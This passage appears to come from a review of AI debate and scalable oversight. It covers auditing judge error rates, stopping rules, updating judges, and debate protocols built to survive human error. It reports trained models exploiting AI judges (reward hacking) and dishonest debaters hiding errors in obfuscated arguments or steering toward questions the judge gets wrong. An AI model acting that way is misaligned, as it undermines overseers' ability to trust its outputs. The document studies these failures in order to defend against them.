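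Ordinary tests would not have predicted these differences. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, compared with 85.9 for a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but the chatbots exploited the larger judge in the familiar way. They did the same with another 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which scored 85.1 and had not learned from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning.

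Reasoning therefore seems to protect a judge from simpler tricks, but it may also lead a model to find tricks that work on stronger judges. This is a problem for using a stronger AI judge in place of correct answers, as Kenton and colleagues suggest for tasks without an answer key. Somebody also has to read the answers, especially when scores jump suddenly, as they did in this study after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

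If a judge can solve the task itself, it avoids the problem by committing to its own answer before reading the proposal. When Zhou used verdicts reached this way as the reward, the judge's false positive rate stayed at zero throughout training.

### What to monitor

The basic precaution is to audit the current debaters regularly on held-back questions, recording the proposer's accuracy and both of the judge's error rates. *EvoRS* (2026), a paper on rewards for open-ended tasks, argues that a fixed set of older answers is not enough because it won't contain the tricks the debaters have learned since.

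The audit needs enough right answers and enough wrong ones. With 200 of each, each error rate has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points, so a rise in the false positive rate from 10% to 20% would usually be visible. If the proposer is right 95% of the time, 400 questions yield only 20 wrong answers, and the standard error at a 10% false positive rate is almost 7 points. The developer should therefore hold back plenty of questions that the proposer still gets wrong.

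| What the audit shows | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises, accuracy doesn't, and the judge accepts more wrong answers | The proposer is exploiting the judge | Return to an earlier version, then add a critic or improve the judge |
| The reward falls and the judge rejects more right answers | The critic is exploiting the judge | Shorten critiques or add a rebuttal |
| Accuracy and both error rates are steady | Training has leveled off | Stop, or move to harder questions |

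In debate, the reward can also stay level while both sides improve. Kenton and colleagues checked for this by having each version of the proposer debate slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. Later proposers won more often against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, which was also when accuracy leveled off.

Accuracy can be misleading too. Models usually answer with some randomness during training, and Wang found that judge training can make those answers more consistent without making the model more capable. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger model's accuracy rose by 23 points when it answered with this randomness, but by only 3.5 points, which was not significant, when it always gave its most likely answer. Developers should measure accuracy with the settings users will get.

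Some checks are possible before training starts. Lyu and colleagues estimated each flaw's exposure from 4,000 sampled answers, about 5% as many as in one of their training runs. But fixing the most exposed flaw is not enough. In four further runs, they blocked one flaw with a rule, and the model exploited another every time. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw the model would exploit next in three of the four runs.

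Arcadia Alignment's selection method can test a whole protocol, but with a critic and a rebuttal it took 52,500 model calls per question, which cost about $500. Without the rebuttal, it would take 2,550 calls, or roughly $24 if each call costs the same. Wells and colleagues estimated that a training run with their smaller model cost about $250, so a small trial run may be the cheaper test.

### Updating the judge

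If the audit shows the judge getting worse, the developer can retrain it on recent answers. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updated a reward model, which scores answers without writing a verdict, at every step of math training. The accuracy of the model being trained did not collapse, whereas with a frozen reward model it fell from about 58% to below 52% after roughly 120 steps.

Each update used one answer that a strict program had confirmed as correct and a version of it that another model had altered to be wrong. In a preliminary test, the program confirmed only 63% of the correct answers, but 96% of the answers it confirmed were correct, so it supplied reliable examples. Because the method needs correct answers, a developer could apply it in debate training only to questions with an answer key and hope that the improvement carried over to other questions.

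*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) updated its reward by comparing the model's latest responses with human demonstrations. A frozen version of the reward favored responses of a certain length, and the model exploited this. In one setting, the model scored 85.8% against a comparison model when trained with the updated reward and 58.1% when trained with the frozen one.

Updating the judge can also conceal hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that the judge and the trained model may settle into a form of hacking that is harder to see. This is most likely when the judge is trained on its own verdicts, because the training then treats its mistakes as correct examples.

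It is safer to keep the judge fixed during each stage of training and revise it between stages. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes several systems that do this, mostly in robotics. One releases a new version of its judge only if that version passes a test on held-out examples. Another revises the judge's criteria when progress stalls and has human experts settle disagreements, which raised the judge's correlation with human ratings from 0.55 to 0.85.

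For a debate judge, that test should include debates from both earlier and current debaters, since a judge can lose old skills while gaining new ones. The developer also needs a second set of held-back questions that it doesn't use to choose the judge. Otherwise, after enough revisions, the chosen version may do well only on the test used to select it. Once a new judge passes, it can reassess debates from the saved versions of the proposer. If it prefers an earlier version to the latest one, the proposer may have been exploiting the old judge.

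Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working better than updating the judge as models become more capable, because the critic improves along with the proposer. But the two methods can be used together, and a critic that has learned to exploit the judge is a reason to update the judge.

### When to stop

A developer can't safely choose the number of training steps in advance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied models learning to write code and found that reward hacking became dominant at substantially different points in training, even between repeated runs of the same training recipe. The amount of hacking at the start did not determine when this happened.

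The developer can instead save the model often and decide beforehand what result will end training. One rule is to stop when TPR − FPR on the held-back questions has fallen by a set amount in two consecutive audits, then return to the version saved before the decline. Requiring two audits prevents many false alarms. If each audit uses fresh questions and has a 5% chance of showing such a fall by luck, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 30 audits will show one, but only about a 7% chance that two consecutive audits will.

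The proposer's accuracy needs a separate rule, because TPR − FPR can stay level while the proposer's answers get worse. If the real tasks have no known answers, both rules can be applied only to similar questions that do. In that case, the developer should also have experts read a sample of answers to the real tasks from each saved version, starting with the versions whose reward rose most since the previous version.

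## How to design a debate that tolerates the judge's mistakes

Training, panels and audits can make wrong verdicts rarer, and the rules of the debate determine how much harm the remaining ones do. A developer can choose rules that give the judge easier questions, or rules under which a false answer has to pass many possible checks instead of one.

### Reducing a claim to one small step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A proposer submits a large change to a program and claims that it works. The critic objects that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The proposer traces the function line by line on that input. The critic disputes the line that calls a library, a package of code that someone else wrote, and the proposer quotes the library's documentation. The critic answers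 that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use, so the judge now only has to look up a version number.

Researchers call this decomposition, and it can prevent many random mistakes. If a judge assesses each step of a 64-step argument correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, they will get all 64 steps right only 53% of the time. If they have to assess only the disputed step, they will be right 99% of the time.

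That advantage disappears if the debaters can predict the judge's errors. If the judge always gets the same 1% of steps wrong, a 64-step argument has a 47% chance of containing at least one such step, which a dishonest debater could exploit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose 2026 paper gave the 23-bit example, define a question's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide it correctly. They prove that if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits of the input and debate combined, or about 20 for a million-bit input. A judge who chooses at random which bits to read saves at most three, even if allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

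These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge reads every bit correctly. They don't establish how many queries a debate needs when the debaters have limited computing power or when some queries require a person's value judgment. Still, a developer who needs only one human judgment per debate can afford to pay a specialist or several people to make it.

### Errors that neither side can find

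Decomposition works only if the honest debater can tell which part of a false argument is wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can prevent this, a problem they called the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose Alice claims that a 300-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two primes of about 150 digits each. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them may be far beyond either debater's ability. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which, so he has to guess. Alice then divides the range he picks into ten smaller ones, and so on.

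After about 150 rounds, only one number is left. The judge divides by it, finds that it isn't a factor, and rules for Alice. The false claim wins even though the judge made no mistake, because Bob had practically no chance of reaching the real factor.

In this case the judge could run the fast test too, but most disputes have no such shortcut. The judge also can't rely on Bob's claim that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments emerged naturally in early experiments, which suggests that training could also produce them.

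One solution is to give up recursive decomposition. In doubly-efficient debate, an earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, the proposer must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then win without unlimited computing power. But in the programming example, the proposer would have to explain how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

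*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a version of this protocol in which the verifier settles the disputed claim using human answers that vary at random.

### Making the proposer bet against the critic's estimates

Prover–estimator debate keeps the decomposition but no longer requires Bob to find the error. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. They proceed as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the main claim is true.
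2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. She splits that subclaim in turn, and they continue until a person can judge what is left.

In each round, Alice receives

reward = *w* × *s* × (*o* − *q*),

and Bob receives the opposite. Here *q* is Bob's probability, and *s* is 1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. In the last round, *o* is the human answer, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, the protocol works out *o* from answers drawn at random according to Bob's estimates for the next level, so Alice can profit when his estimates contradict each other. The weight *w* grows from round to round.

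Consider a single level with ten subclaims, one of them false, where neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice also gains nothing on average by saying "too high", so an obfuscated argument gives her no advantage in this round. If she knows that all ten subclaims are true, she can say "too low" and gain 0.1 every time.

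However, Bob can also use low estimates against a correct argument. If the main claim needs all ten subclaims to be true, Bob can say that one of them is surely false without saying which. He then gives the main claim a probability of zero, although each of his ten estimates is off by only 0.1.

The protocol therefore needs an assumption called stability. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *δ*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρδ*. For the argument that needs all ten subclaims, *ρ* is 10. The protocol gives each round *ρ* times as much weight as the previous one, so that Alice's gains from Bob's small errors on the subclaims can make up for her loss from his large error on the main claim.

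Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for a debate with *d* levels of splitting. If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument, her average reward is at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. And whatever strategy Alice chooses, Bob has a reply that keeps her average reward, over many questions, below

(Alice's accuracy)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

where Bob can make *η* smaller by using more computation. The second result doesn't need stability, so an unstable argument can cost an honest Alice the debate but gives a dishonest one no advantage. The paper's first version had an error in the main theorem because of the way it defined stability, which three later co-authors found and corrected.

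Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice, but the bound grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is now the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if Alice splits each claim into a few subclaims.

The proofs assume the human answer in the last round is correct, and that round carries the most weight. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/256, while a wrong human answer in the last round can lower her reward by 1. An error rate of about 0.4% on the final claims could therefore cancel her guaranteed reward. The protocol deals with errors that the debaters can't locate, but it makes the judge's accuracy in the last round more important.

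### Rejecting arguments that are too fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) uses the same kind of stability more directly. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion depends too heavily on small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that one until a person can judge it.

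Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance (about 26%) of picking a false one. He doesn't need to know which ones are false, so Alice gains nothing by hiding them.

If Alice instead says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false statement can change the result, and Bob's chance of finding it may be only 1 in 50. The protocol lets Bob reject this argument as too sensitive, even if it is true.

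The measure of sensitivity, *ρ*, is called fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim *i* a weight *tᵢ* of zero or more, so that every set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, and that sum is *ρ*. With 66 supporting papers, reversing any 17 of them changes the majority, so each gets a weight of 1/17 and *ρ* = 66/17 ≈ 3.9. Bob then picks one subclaim at random, choosing subclaim *i* with probability *tᵢ*/*ρ*. If Alice's conclusion is false, he picks a false statement with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

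One run of a debate with *d* levels catches a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. The table applies this bound to a debate in which Alice uses the same kind of majority argument at each of three levels. A complete check would require 99³, or 970,299, human judgments.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | False statements needed if the claim is false | Sensitivity *ρ* | Runs for a 95% chance of catching her |
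|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50.0 | About 374,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | About 2,300 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 174 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 50 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 22 |

Li and colleagues also prove that the number of human judgments must grow in proportion to *ρ*^*d* if a protocol can only ask people questions and has no other knowledge of how they judge. For the argument with 66 papers, any method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 53 judgments, so the protocol is already fairly close to that minimum.

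It also improves on prover–estimator debate because its guarantee holds for each question separately instead of on average. Honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. In prover–estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's. Here too, an honest Alice has to know the answers to her subclaims.

This protocol also assumes that the judge is right about the final claim. Even random errors matter if the developer rejects Alice after one failed run. With a 1% error rate, the developer would reject an honest Alice 83% of the time over 174 runs. The developer could instead reject Alice only if she fails more than a set number of runs. An honest Alice would fail about 1% of runs and a dishonest one at least 2.7%, so about 700 runs would keep the chances of rejecting an honest Alice and accepting a dishonest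 one each near 5%.

Systematic errors are harder to handle. A dishonest Bob could ignore the random choice of subclaim and steer the debate toward a claim that the judge always gets wrong. Software could prevent this by drawing the subclaim for him, since the probabilities follow from Alice's stated argument.

Low sensitivity in an argument makes it harder for a dishonest Alice to win, because the judge must make many errors for her false statements to go undetected. With 66 supporting papers and one level, the judge would have to be wrong about at least 17 of the 99 papers, or 17%, to miss every false statement. With three levels, that minimum falls to 17³ out of 99³, or only 0.5%. Adding levels therefore gives the judge smaller questions but lowers the share the judge can get wrong before all the false statements could go undetected.

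### Letting the opponent overwrite some answers

In May 2025, Irving proposed building a margin for human error into the rules. The proposal assumes that people answer at most a fraction *ε* of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who argues against Alice's claim, may choose a set of questions on which to replace the human answer with his own. A classifier *R* marks these questions, and they can make up at most a fraction *ε* of the questions drawn from an agreed distribution *μ*:

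Pr(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ *ε* for *x* drawn from *μ*.

If Alice's claim is false and would win only because of human mistakes, Bob can choose those mistakes as his set, replace them with the right answers and win. If her claim is true, she wins only if her argument holds whichever set he chooses. So with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to a fraction *ε* of errors.

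In the 99-paper example with one level of splitting, suppose the papers account for 99 of 10,000 equally likely questions in *μ*. If *ε* is 0.1%, Bob can overwrite ten answers. He can defeat an argument supported by 55 papers by changing six answers, but not one supported by 66, because he would have to change 17.

If *ε* is 1%, Bob can overwrite 100 answers, which covers all 99 papers. Alice then can't win with any argument based on those papers, however strong their evidence is. A comment on the proposal raised this problem with an analogy to an oracle that correctly answers whether any given computer program eventually stops. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant to one program, so Bob could overwrite all the relevant ones. A developer could reduce the problem by setting a separate limit for each subject, but would then have to assume that people's errors don't cluster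 in any one subject.

Bob also can't write down his choice for every possible question. Irving suggested using a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, who decides whether to reject the human answer to a given question. The developer resets Cliff before each decision, so his choices can't depend on earlier ones. To check that he stays within the limit, the developer tests him on questions drawn from *μ*. If he rejects none of the human answers to 3,000 questions, the developer can be 95% confident that his rejection rate is below 0.1%. But Cliff must work out in advance which human answers might be wrong, which could be very hard.

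According to Li and colleagues, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) have since constructed efficient proofs for some computations that remain correct when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. These proofs use a single prover instead of two debaters. Li and colleagues show that an argument with this robustness has a sensitivity of at most about 1/*ε*. Tolerance of human error and resistance to obfuscation therefore both favor arguments that rest on plenty of evidence.

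### What the error limit refers to

The limit is of little use unless the developer says which questions it covers. It could cover the natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, or the questions that trained debaters leave for the judge. Debaters may steer toward questions people get wrong, so a judge who errs on only 0.1% of natural questions could still give the wrong verdict in most debates.

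A developer can observe the questions that trained debaters produce, but may not know the natural distribution. Measuring *ε* on the debaters' questions is also more relevant to the verdicts, though the developer would have to repeat the measurement as training changes the questions. In either case, the claim that people are wrong on at most a fraction *ε* remains an assumption.

Irving had wanted assumptions about people that experiments could test. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked how anyone could verify this one. He objected that many of the questions people would have to answer have no source of correct answers to check theirs against.

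Irving replied that more time, people and expertise sometimes produce more accurate answers. If the developer knows *μ*, comparing ordinary answers with these better ones gives some information about *ε*. The comparison can reveal mistakes caused by haste or ignorance. If 3,000 ordinary answers all matched those of a careful team, the two would probably disagree on less than 0.1% of questions. But the comparison can't detect mistakes that the careful team also makes, so Dai's objection still applies to those.

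Irving's other suggestion, which he acknowledged "isn't amazing", was to choose *ε* by what the system can tolerate. The developer would raise it until the debates stopped making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. This gives the largest safety margin that still allows useful work, but it doesn't show that the margin is large enough. If people are wrong on 0.5% of questions and the debates stop being useful above 0.1%, the developer will set *ε* just under 0.1%, well below the real error rate.

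### Human input in the safety case

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, included these requirements in its outline of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton et al., 2025) combines debate with exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Together, these are supposed to solve outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI system a training objective that matches what its developers want.

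Exploration guarantees assure that training has tried enough different strategies to find the ones the rules reward. A solution to obfuscated arguments should make honesty one of those strategies. But where an argument reaches a person, human input determines what the rules count as true. If people give systematically wrong answers, thorough exploration will only help the debaters find those errors, and even a perfect protocol will reward the wrong conclusion.

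Irving's error protocol, from the same month, was meant to weaken this requirement. It would let human input be wrong in some unknown places, as long as the developer could justify a limit on how often it was wrong.

People disagree about whether humans can meet such conditions for systems much more capable than themselves. In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they began by looking for their largest disagreements. Yudkowsky expected that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could achieve superalignment, the task of aligning AI systems far more capable than people. Irving, by then chief scientist of a new organization called Resolution, indicated that he strongly disagreed.

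The work on protocols supports Irving by showing that a judge who understands only one small claim can in principle supervise a much larger argument, and that researchers have made progress on the obfuscation problem since 2020. But the proofs assume some of the conditions that are hardest to meet in practice, which supports Yudkowsky. An institution would still have to find out how often its judges are wrong on the questions that trained debaters choose, and make sure that training produces the honest strategies that the theorems describe.
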